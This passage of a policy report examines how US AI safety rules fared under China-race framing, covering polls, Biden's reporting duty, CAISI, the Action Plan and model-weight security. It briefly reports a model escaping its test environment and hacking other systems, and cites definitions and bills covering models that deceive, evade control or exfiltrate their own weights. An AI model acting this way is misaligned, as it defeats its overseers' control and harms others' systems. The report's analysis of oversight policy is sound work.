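| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | US adults | 80% | 9% | 79% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | 62% | 20% | A majority |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Registered voters | About 80% | About 20% | A majority |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 69% | 19% | 62% |

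In April 2026, Change Research told 2,702 registered voters that stricter AI rules might give China the lead, and a majority still wanted the rules (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it. In October 2026, over 70 percent of voters in Iowa and Ohio preferred safety measures to winning the AI race (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*).

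These voters care about the race. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults a similar question in June 2026, and 43 percent said American leadership was extremely or very important (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). The figure was 54 percent among Republicans and 34 percent among Democrats. Another 34 percent of all adults called it somewhat important, which brings Pew's total to 77 percent, close to Gallup's. A writer can therefore make Americans look more or less eager to beat China by choosing whether to count the people who answered "somewhat important."

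Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was. An appeal to protect America's lead may therefore puzzle many in its audience.

Competition also divides the parties more than safety does. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, but they differed on competition with other countries. Provisions on loss of control may be easy to trade away in a security bill, but in AIPI's poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk and that Congress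 should make sure it is addressed.

### Whether security wording adds support

In the same poll, AIPI asked about several forms of model testing, using more security language in some questions than in others. Each question included supporters' and critics' arguments.

| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release, focused on national security risks | 59% | 56% | 65% |
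| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests, including for weaponization by "bad actors" | 71% | 72% | 72% |

Republicans supported the national security tests and the safety review about equally, while Democratic support was eight points lower for the national security tests. If the wording caused that difference, the national security framing reduced support among Democrats without increasing it among Republicans.

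But the proposals differed in substance as well as wording. The first described a program already running, and the third described a bill before Congress. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) mentions split-sample experiments, in which random groups answer different versions of a question, but the published results don't list separate groups for these items. Each party also had only about 350 respondents, so a difference of several points could be noise.

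Security arguments are more popular than appeals to developers' freedom. In the same poll, 71 percent prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17 percent prioritized giving developers freedom to innovate. Respondents also preferred safety review to rapid development, 69 percent to 19. Seventy percent, including 71 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats, supported requiring developers to protect their systems against foreign governments.

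Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that advocates AI safeguards, published a May 2026 survey of 750 Republican voters, *National Tracking Poll #2605066*. In it, 81 percent said the government should be able to delay a model's release if national security experts determined that the model posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. Two months later, the survey company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about similar powers without mentioning China, and 80 percent supported federal authority to block a risky system (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). The samples differ, so the similar results prove little, but they give no sign that the rule needed the security argument to win support.

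### Experiments on other messages

A good test would show randomly assigned groups the same rule with different reasons for it. One group would read that the rule prevents accidents, another that it protects national security, and a third that it helps the country beat China. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. If support is near 70 percent, each group would need about 1,300 people, or nearly 4,000 in total, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups.

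For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account lowered support for regulation. Messages can therefore change opinion on AI rules, so a message about China might too.

A seven-country study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between imaginary policies whose features vary at random. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The study is good evidence about which rules people want, but it didn't test which reasons would persuade them to support those rules.

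The research firm Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal focus groups in July and August 2026. Participants used dials to register their reactions as they listened. The first script cited warnings about catastrophic risk from Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script instead described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This script had a "sizable persuasive effect," according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

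Conservatives in these groups worried more than liberals about China getting American chips. Some of the men raised the race argument themselves, saying that if the United States regulated its own companies, nothing would make China do the same. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, an option that people making the race argument usually leave out. But focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so these results are better for generating ideas than for measuring effects.

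### Why high support can mislead

Support for AI rules tends to be highest when respondents hear no argument against them. In AIPI's poll, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch," which was presented without any objection. Support for the three testing proposals, which were presented with critics' arguments, was 15 to 27 points lower. Some of that gap must reflect the proposals themselves, since very few people oppose an off switch. But a real bill faces months of objections from people paid to make them, and the drop in the America's New Majority Project poll suggests that the China objection can reduce support.

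These questions are also vague about the downsides of regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 86 percent of 1,202 adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed, but the question did not specify how long the delay would be. In the same poll, 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, but Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) noted that it was unclear how they ranked that against safety.

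Gallup's wording may also have affected the answers. It asked about "maintaining" rules, which makes the cautious choice sound like leaving things as they are, whereas a new federal testing requirement would change the law.

Another problem is salience, or how much an issue matters to people when nobody has just asked them about it. Members of Congress can safely ignore opinions that don't affect how people vote. Earlier in 2026, more than 60 percent of both Democrats and Republicans told Ipsos that the government should regulate AI. But when pollsters ask people what is on their minds, AI and data centers "aren't rising to the top of the list," the Ipsos pollster Alec Tyson said in an article carried by techyes (2026).

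AI became more prominent before the November elections. In late September, 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). But much of the new attention was on jobs and data centers, and a candidate could oppose a local data center without taking a position on testing frontier models.

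Voters also lack an obvious way to punish inaction. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI and 21 percent trusted Republicans more, while 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. Quinnipiac released its 86 percent figure the day after the White House announced its accord with AI companies. Political leaders had already seen many similar polls, but they still chose a voluntary measure.

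### The people who can block a bill

Most Americans already favor safety rules without the China argument, so advocates don't need it to win majority support. In the Change Research poll, a majority still favored the rules when the question used China as an argument against them. The China argument might still make supporters care more or make them harder to sway with later attacks, but no published experiment has tested either effect.

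If security framing is worth using despite its drawbacks, the main reason is probably its effect on a few officials, such as a House speaker who controls the schedule, a committee chair, a senator who objects to unanimous consent, or a president with a veto. Public polls provide almost no evidence of how these officials respond, and no published survey appears to have tested these wordings on members of Congress or their staff. These officials also hear the race argument from people with much more influence than a pollster. In comments on the AI Action Plan quoted by Abiri, OpenAI warned the administration of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030."

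The effect on officials could be much larger or smaller than the effect on the public. A senator who privately fears that a testing rule would help China might change position after hearing that it protects American models from theft. A senator who opposes the rule because companies in the state dislike it could cite China in public but stay opposed however its sponsors describe it. A poll of 1,000 voters can't show advocates which kind of senator they are dealing with, and they need to know that before they give up parts of a bill to win the senator's vote.

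## What the government's texts kept and dropped between 2023 and 2025

The first binding federal duty on frontier AI developers rested on a national security law, the Defense Production Act. President Biden created the duty on October 30, 2023, in Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of the order gave tasks to federal agencies, but in section 4.2 Biden instructed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies.

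Comparing this short-lived duty with later texts shows which parts of federal AI safety policy remained under an administration that put winning the AI race first.

### What companies had to report

Companies building "dual-use foundation models" had to give the government three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who held the model weights, and how they protected those
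- the results of red-team tests, in which people attack or misuse a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done about the problems

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity. Developers had to start reporting when they planned to train a model, so officials could learn about it long before its release, while only the developer's own staff were using it.

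The order defined these models partly by the harm they could do, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation." A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The third example, loss of control, appeared in a duty based on defense law.

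The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was supposed to write guidance on testing. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software tools to influence events, and self-replication.

Section 4.2 imposed a duty to report. It did not expressly order companies to run any tests, and it gave Commerce no power to delay a model that did badly on them.

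Nobody can test a model before it exists, so Biden's order used computing power as a stand-in for danger. Until Commerce chose something better, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, each a single step of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with a trillion weights that learned from 17 trillion tokens would therefore just cross the line:

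6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26

Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a threshold a thousand times lower. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, at which 10^26 operations would take a million seconds, or about twelve days. Training is slower in practice, so the order covered clusters that could train a reportable model within weeks.

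### Safety tests as defense supply

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would require companies to notify BIS every quarter if they planned a training run or a cluster above the thresholds within the next six months. Companies would then have 30 days to answer BIS's follow-up questions.

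BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split evenly among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. This work seems unlikely to let China catch up, since no release had to wait for Commerce's approval. Storing the reports was a more awkward problem, because they would give the government details of how each company protected its models. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on storing it.

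The Defense Production Act is meant to secure supplies for national defense, so BIS had to justify its questions about safety tests as a matter of supply. It reasoned that military contractors would want to build frontier models into their products, and that an unreliable model could cause accidents that injure or kill people. The government therefore needed to know how developers had tested their models and whether an enemy could tamper with them. BIS also pointed out that the act treats the international competitiveness of American industry as part of national defense, and suggested that the developers' reports would help officials decide whether to "stimulate development" of more models.

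Biden's Commerce Department was using both the security argument and the commercial one ten months before the AI Action Plan. Its proposed rule kept evasion of human control in its definition and self-replication among the tests of interest, although critics expect security framing to push out harms that don't involve an enemy. The approach limited openness, because the act bars the government from publishing what companies report unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. The reporting duty didn't cover job losses, which Biden's order discussed elsewhere. It covered discrimination only indirectly, through the order's definition of red-teaming, which included looking for discriminatory outputs.

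The act gave the duty some force, since anyone who willfully refuses to report risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. It also left the duty open to legal challenge. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argued that presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden lacked the authority for parts of the order. That question became moot under the next president.

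### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th among 78 of Biden's actions. The stated reasons concern diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation, with no mention of AI or China.

Trump gave the competitive reason three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for the Action Plan. It also required officials to identify actions taken under Biden's order that might conflict with this policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. If they couldn't do so immediately, they had to grant every available exemption until they could. Commerce never finalized the reporting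 rule, which AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists as not enacted.

The Action Plan says Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime," according to AGORA's copy of the text. The objection is to what the order might have led to. David Sacks made a similar objection to voluntary vetting in 2026. Supporters of a modest reporting duty have no good answer to it, because they often do hope the duty will lead to something stronger.

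Trump revoked Biden's AI order but left in place the security powers behind it. The order had used emergency powers meant for foreign hacking to direct the Commerce Department to write rules that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models. When Trump notified Congress of the revocation in March 2025, he noted that the underlying cyber emergency was still in effect. The Defense Production Act, which the order also used, remained law.

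Arguably, the duty ended because it was part of an order that also promised to advance equity and support labor unions. The revocation was aimed at policies of that sort, and a rule solely about security might have lasted longer.

The AI Diffusion Rule is some evidence against this. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 as an export control, and it had no equity provisions. It would have created the first export controls on model weights and required licenses worldwide for certain advanced chips. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to the law firm Steptoe.

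Neither rule needed a vote in Congress or survived the change of president. The two cases can't show how a statute would have fared, or whether the same rules would have lasted longer if justified on safety grounds alone.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute never had the power to compel anyone, and developers took part through voluntary agreements. NIST set it up after Biden's order, and it worked with more than 200 partners in universities, industry and allied countries. It aimed to develop scientific benchmarks for measuring risk and to promote best practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

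Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's conversion into CAISI on June 3, 2025.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) keeps much of the earlier work. CAISI would write guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models. The tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

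The statement omits evasion of human control, self-replication and discriminatory outputs. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but "demonstrable" makes it harder to include loss of control, because it's hard to demonstrate a disaster of that kind before it happens. Still, the change is smaller than the new name suggests, because when Biden told NIST to develop benchmarks for harmful capabilities, his examples were also cybersecurity and biosecurity.

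The government kept some interest in deceptive AI, but now directed it at foreign systems. Under the statement, CAISI would look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. The statement doesn't give it a similar task of checking whether American models deceive their own developers.

Other tasks had little to do with safety. CAISI would compare American and foreign systems, assess the state of international competition, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments." Before the rebranding, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the body had focused on defining AI's risks and advising on how to reduce them.

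Lutnick also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." This came close to calling security framing itself a pretext for regulation, and an official who suspects that will be hard to persuade with another security argument. But he then promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards." Carvao (2025), writing the next day, called the language "somewhat contradictory."

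### What the White House heard before it wrote the plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what the Action Plan should contain. In some of the replies, safety advocates and AI companies had already adapted their language to the new administration.

Anthropic (2025) presented its proposals as ways to strengthen "America's dominance and leadership" in AI. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build up the government's ability to test American and foreign models. In support, it reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic also wrote that developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them.

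To improve laboratory security, Anthropic wanted intelligence agencies to share warnings with developers, and it wanted NIST to write standards for protecting the computers that train and run models. It suggested using federal purchasing requirements to encourage companies to improve their security. It also proposed a study of the security needed to keep control of "highly agentic models," which act with little supervision.

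OpenAI (2025) printed Trump's sentence about global dominance at the top of its letter. It asked for protection from state AI laws and for a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" with the government, as quoted by the privacy association IAPP. Fortune (2025) noted the letter's frequent references to China, which OpenAI suggested would benefit if American companies had to comply with burdensome state rules. Both companies talked about national security, but OpenAI used it to argue for relief from regulation, and the other company for stronger testing and possibly a mandate.

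The biosecurity groups were careful to sound unthreatening. In *Public Comment*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, Carter and Teran called AI safeguards "critical to the competitiveness of U.S. industry." They asked the administration to elevate the AI Safety Institute and pointed out that the institute did not set regulatory requirements. They also asked the administration to strengthen the federal framework on synthetic DNA that Biden's order had led to, and to fund research on safeguards for biological AI tools and agents. None of these requests would have imposed a new binding duty on AI developers.

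The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for biosecurity testing by "AISI or its equivalent," which suggests that its experts already doubted the institute's name would last. In *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) agreed that the government should avoid excessive regulation and argued that testing would help American companies by increasing trust. They noted as evidence that the DNA companies that had led on screening also led the market. But a large, profitable company can afford screening more easily than a small one, so market success may explain the screening.

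These submissions were initial proposals, but they already included a good deal of compromise. That makes it hard to measure dilution by comparing them with the final plan, because advocates may have left out what they thought they couldn't get.

### The verbs in the Action Plan

Even the plan's strongest sentences could not bind anyone outside government without further action. Its verbs still show how much pressure the administration was willing to put on different groups.

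| Subject | What the plan recommends | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | "Evaluate" frontier systems "in partnership with" their developers | CAISI and other agencies |
| Protection from theft | "Collaborate" with developers to help them protect "AI innovations" | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies |
| Interpretability (understanding how models work) and control | "Launch" a research program | The Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation |
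| Synthetic DNA | "Require" the use of suppliers that screen orders, and "create enforcement mechanisms" | Institutions with federal research funding |
| Political bias | Buy only from developers who keep their models free of it | Federal buyers, and developers who want their business |

Protecting model weights from theft fits the China argument better than any other measure, so the row on theft is the most revealing. Biden's order required companies to tell the government how they protected their weights. Under the Action Plan, agencies offer help that companies can decline. The Trump administration also called for new data center security standards strict enough to resist the most capable foreign governments, but those were for military and intelligence use.

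By contrast, the plan recommended stricter rules on DNA screening. Both biosecurity groups had asked the administration to keep the existing framework, and the plan also called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation." The requirement would fall on the laboratories that buy DNA, many of them at universities, and the government could make it a condition of their funding. It would place no burden on AI companies, so the argument about racing China hardly applied. The administration seems to have been more willing to use the word "require" when the rule applied to someone other than an AI developer.

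The row on political bias is the exception. It describes a contract condition that would bind frontier developers but does not concern accidents, weapons or loss of control. So the administration was willing to impose conditions on AI companies when it cared about the subject.

The plan kept loss of control as a research topic. Its program on interpretability and control could produce methods that developers need, and Anthropic praised it as important work. But the plan would not require any company to use the results, or to report when its model had tried to evade control.

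The plan added nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons to Lutnick's list of weapons risks. The administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations. The verb "mandate" also appears in the plan, in a recommendation that federal agencies give their employees access to frontier language models wherever these would help their work.

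### Continuity or a change of purpose

Several groups that wanted stronger safeguards were pleased. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed CAISI as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He added that lawmakers still had to give it enough resources and authority.

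In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, praised the plan's sections on testing, interpretability and laboratory security. Bullock also liked the plan's restraint toward state laws, since it stopped well short of the broad moratorium that the Senate had just rejected 99 to 1.

Anthropic's response was more mixed. The company found many of its recommendations in the plan, but it wanted developers to be required to report publicly on their safety testing. It also objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China, because it thought this would waste an American advantage.

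Carvao saw the new name as a move between "two competing visions for AI governance." The texts partly support this reading, because opposing foreign regulation and tracking the competition are new purposes for a safety body. They also support Carson on the narrower question of tasks, because CAISI kept the job of testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. It lost no power over developers, since the institute had never had any.

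The two readings differ partly because they use different baselines. CAISI had similar tools to the old institute but a narrower list of risks. The loss is much larger when compared with everything the federal government was doing in 2024, because the only binding duty on frontier developers had ended.

From the broad agenda in Biden's order, the Trump administration kept weapons testing, cybersecurity and DNA screening, and dropped the commitments on equity. Security arguments may have helped the first three survive, but officials worried about China and terrorism might have kept them however earlier advocates had described them. Security framing alone also can't explain why CAISI's list of risks dropped loss of control, because the 2023 reporting duty was a security measure too and had included that risk.

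| Question | Reporting duty, 2023 | CAISI statement, June 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes a duty? | Developers above the computing threshold and owners of very large clusters | CAISI; developers take part by agreement | Federal agencies; on DNA orders, federally funded institutions |
| Legal instrument | Executive order based on the Defense Production Act | Department announcement | Policy plan |
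| Risks | Mainly misuse, theft and loss of control | Mainly misuse and foreign models | Misuse, theft and foreign models; loss of control as a research topic |
| Penalty | Fine or prison for willful refusal to report | None for developers | None for developers on safety; enforcement proposed for DNA orders |
| Who can check compliance? | Commerce, in confidence | No duty on developers to check; CAISI tests by agreement | No safety duty on developers to check; agencies test in partnership with them |
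| How easily undone? | The next president revoked it on day one | Commerce can rewrite it | The administration can replace or ignore it |

Official wording doesn't reliably show what agencies then did. Biden's order called for reports "on an ongoing basis," but Commerce sent out a survey and never finalized the rule that would have made quarterly reports routine. On the other hand, a company that depends on government contracts may find it hard to refuse even a voluntary invitation to collaborate. How many models CAISI went on to test, and whether anyone enforced the DNA requirement, depended on staff, money and attention that the plan could not guarantee.

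In June 2026, Trump released Executive Order 14409, a voluntary testing order. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

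## Protecting model weights from theft

A security argument should be most likely to win a binding rule on frontier developers when the rule protects model weights, because people worried about accidents and people worried about China want nearly the same protections. The federal government has tried several times since January 2025 to impose such a rule. An export control that would have bound developers never took effect. Congress then passed a law requiring the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI contractors, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published them.

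### How weights get out

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organization RAND, is the standard account of how model weights could be stolen. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. An outsider might exploit a software flaw or trick an employee into giving up a password. An insider with access might copy the weights for money, out of conviction or under threat. A supplier of chips, software or cloud computing might provide a product that a spy has tampered with.

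The researchers chose to study weights because a thief who has them can skip almost all the work of developing a model. A rival with stolen weights mainly needs enough computers to run the model, rather than the data, chips and methods to train one. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the best of its time, citing leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both companies had given copies to outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in.

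Weight files are enormous, which helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could send that out over a connection of one gigabit per second in about four and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the same theft takes about six months, and someone has a good chance of noticing.

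Developers can't keep model weights on machines disconnected from the internet, because customers use the models all day. RAND proposes, as a partial solution, an interface that lets other software use the weights but not copy them, since few employees need to read the whole file.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers by their resources and defined a security level to match each group. The budgets are rough ceilings for a single operation.

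| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

A developer worried about criminals might settle for level 3, but one that expects the Chinese government to want its best model needs level 4 or 5. Officials who take the China argument seriously would therefore need a stricter rule than ordinary safety concerns would require. That rule would also be more expensive, which is awkward for an administration that wants developers to move fast.

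*Security*, a talk on data center security published by the research group FAR.AI, noted that the leading companies don't state publicly which level they have reached. What they do publish suggests that they are well short of level 5. When Anthropic tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups but not state programs that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends roughly level 2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations don't show what security the company has built.

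When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgment that level 5 security was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. That year, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of the requirements for reaching it. A law mandating level 5 immediately would therefore require developers to do something nobody knows how to do, but that is no reason to leave them without a legal minimum.

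### Four attempts at a rule

| Question | Export control, January 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | NSA guidance, December 2025 | Contractor rules, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes a duty? | Companies sending closed weights abroad | Federal agencies | The NSA | The Pentagon; its AI contractors once it writes the rules |
| Legal instrument | Regulation under export control law | Policy plan | Statute | Statute, applied through contracts |
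| Risks | Foreign access to weights | Theft and other security threats | Theft and sabotage by foreign states | Theft, tampering and insider threats |
| Penalty | Fines and prison | None | None | Loss of business, once the rules exist |
| Who can check compliance? | Commerce | No duty on developers to check | No duty on developers to check | The Pentagon, perhaps with outside assessors |
| How easily undone? | Commerce rescinded it before companies had to comply | The administration can ignore it | Congress has to repeal it, but the NSA decides how much to write | Congress has to repeal it, but the Pentagon can write weak rules |

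The export control was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a company to get a license before sending abroad the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted models with public weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best public one.

This rule was the only one of the four that would have put a duty directly on developers across the industry, but it was poorly suited to preventing theft. Export licenses govern what companies deliberately send abroad, so requiring them would not directly stop a spy from stealing weights. The rule would have helped mostly by limiting where copies could be stored and by setting security conditions for some foreign data centers.

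After the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, it used its Action Plan to offer developers help protecting model weights. Its stated reason, in AGORA's copy of the plan, was "maintaining American leadership" in AI. Officials accepted the security argument for protecting weights but chose a voluntary measure.

### The NSA's playbook

In June 2025, four House members, including the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the select committee on China, proposed the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would have required the NSA to write a "playbook" for defending advanced AI from theft. MeriTalk quoted the chair, John Moolenaar, as saying, "It's simple: the U.S. must win the AI race."

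The sponsors looked beyond ordinary espionage and wanted the NSA to say which levels of security, if any, would require the government to be heavily involved in developing or overseeing the most advanced systems. The agency would also have had to describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a secure government facility. Although the bill was about theft by foreign powers and its sponsors specialize in China, they still added that nothing in the clause on government involvement would "authorize or require any regulatory or enforcement action."

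Senators introduced a narrower version in November, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). A month later, Congress passed the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) with a similar but more limited provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025).

| | House bill, June 2025 | Senate bill, November 2025 | Section 6601, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and other well-resourced groups | States and other well-resourced groups | States |
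| Names model weights? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lists autonomy and self-improvement among dangerous abilities? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Study of a government-run project? | Yes | No | No |
| Contact with AI developers | Required | Required | Optional |
| Final report to Congress | Within 270 days | Within 365 days | None required |
| Public version | Required | Required | The NSA decides who sees it |

The text now covers fewer risks, provides for less openness and has no deadline, which is dilution by the definition used here. The race argument can't easily explain these changes, because no version imposed duties on developers, so none could have slowed them down. Congress may have trimmed the text to fit a large law, or the NSA may have wanted more discretion. In either case, the China argument got the subject into a statute but didn't prevent the details from being weakened.

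The guidance could still help developers that want to reach level 4, because they need to know how foreign agencies attack, and the NSA knows more about this than any company does. It can also supply the technical content for a later binding rule.

### Rules for Pentagon contractors

Another provision of the same law could have more force. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress told the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the Pentagon acquires, and then to amend its purchasing regulations "or take other similar action" to make contractors follow it. The provision lists model weights among the things to protect. The strictest requirements must provide security similar to what the government requires for its own national security systems, so Congress was clearly thinking about state attackers.

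Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called the provision "an important first." The title refers to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which defense contractors must show, sometimes to outside assessors, that they meet the Pentagon's security rules. Under a similar program for AI developers, outsiders could check the companies' security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* also welcomed the provision.

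However, the duty would apply only to companies that develop, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon, and only for systems the Pentagon acquires. A developer's staff may use its strongest model for months before the government buys it. That is the model a foreign spy would most want, and the rule might not cover its weights. A developer with no Pentagon contract, whether by choice or after a dispute, would have no duty under the rule.

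Congress also wrote the race argument into the provision. Before imposing requirements, the Secretary has to consider American "technological leadership" and weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks. Such weighing is normal, and a careful official could conclude that losing a model to China would do more harm than a few weeks' delay. But the provision leaves that judgment to a department that has already shown a preference for speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment."

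Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote that memo and warn that Congress may have to keep pressing for a serious analysis. The Pentagon owed the defense committees a status update by June 16, 2026, but the law sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. In July, Basumallik and colleagues were still discussing how the framework might turn out.

A neighboring provision, Section 1512, does have deadlines, but it governs the Pentagon's own systems. It requires a security policy covering dangers such as data poisoning and unauthorized access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Pentagon also had to report to Congress by August 31 on gaps in its AI security and any further powers it needed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting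 red tape*.

### The fiscal 2027 drafts

The drafts of the next defense bill address weight security mostly through reporting. The Senate version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has a section titled "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors" and another on prototypes of secure AI data centers. A subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, as well as a framework for deploying new models rapidly.

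Two other proposals from June 2026 went further. One, the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) from Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would have the Pentagon prepare strategies for protecting weights and assess the value of running its own secure project to build AGI. The assessment would revive an idea that had been dropped from the playbook bill.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which has an unusually broad list of incidents at companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. The list includes theft of weights by people, cases where "a model autonomously attempts to exfiltrate" its own weights, deceptive behavior, and evasion of safeguards.

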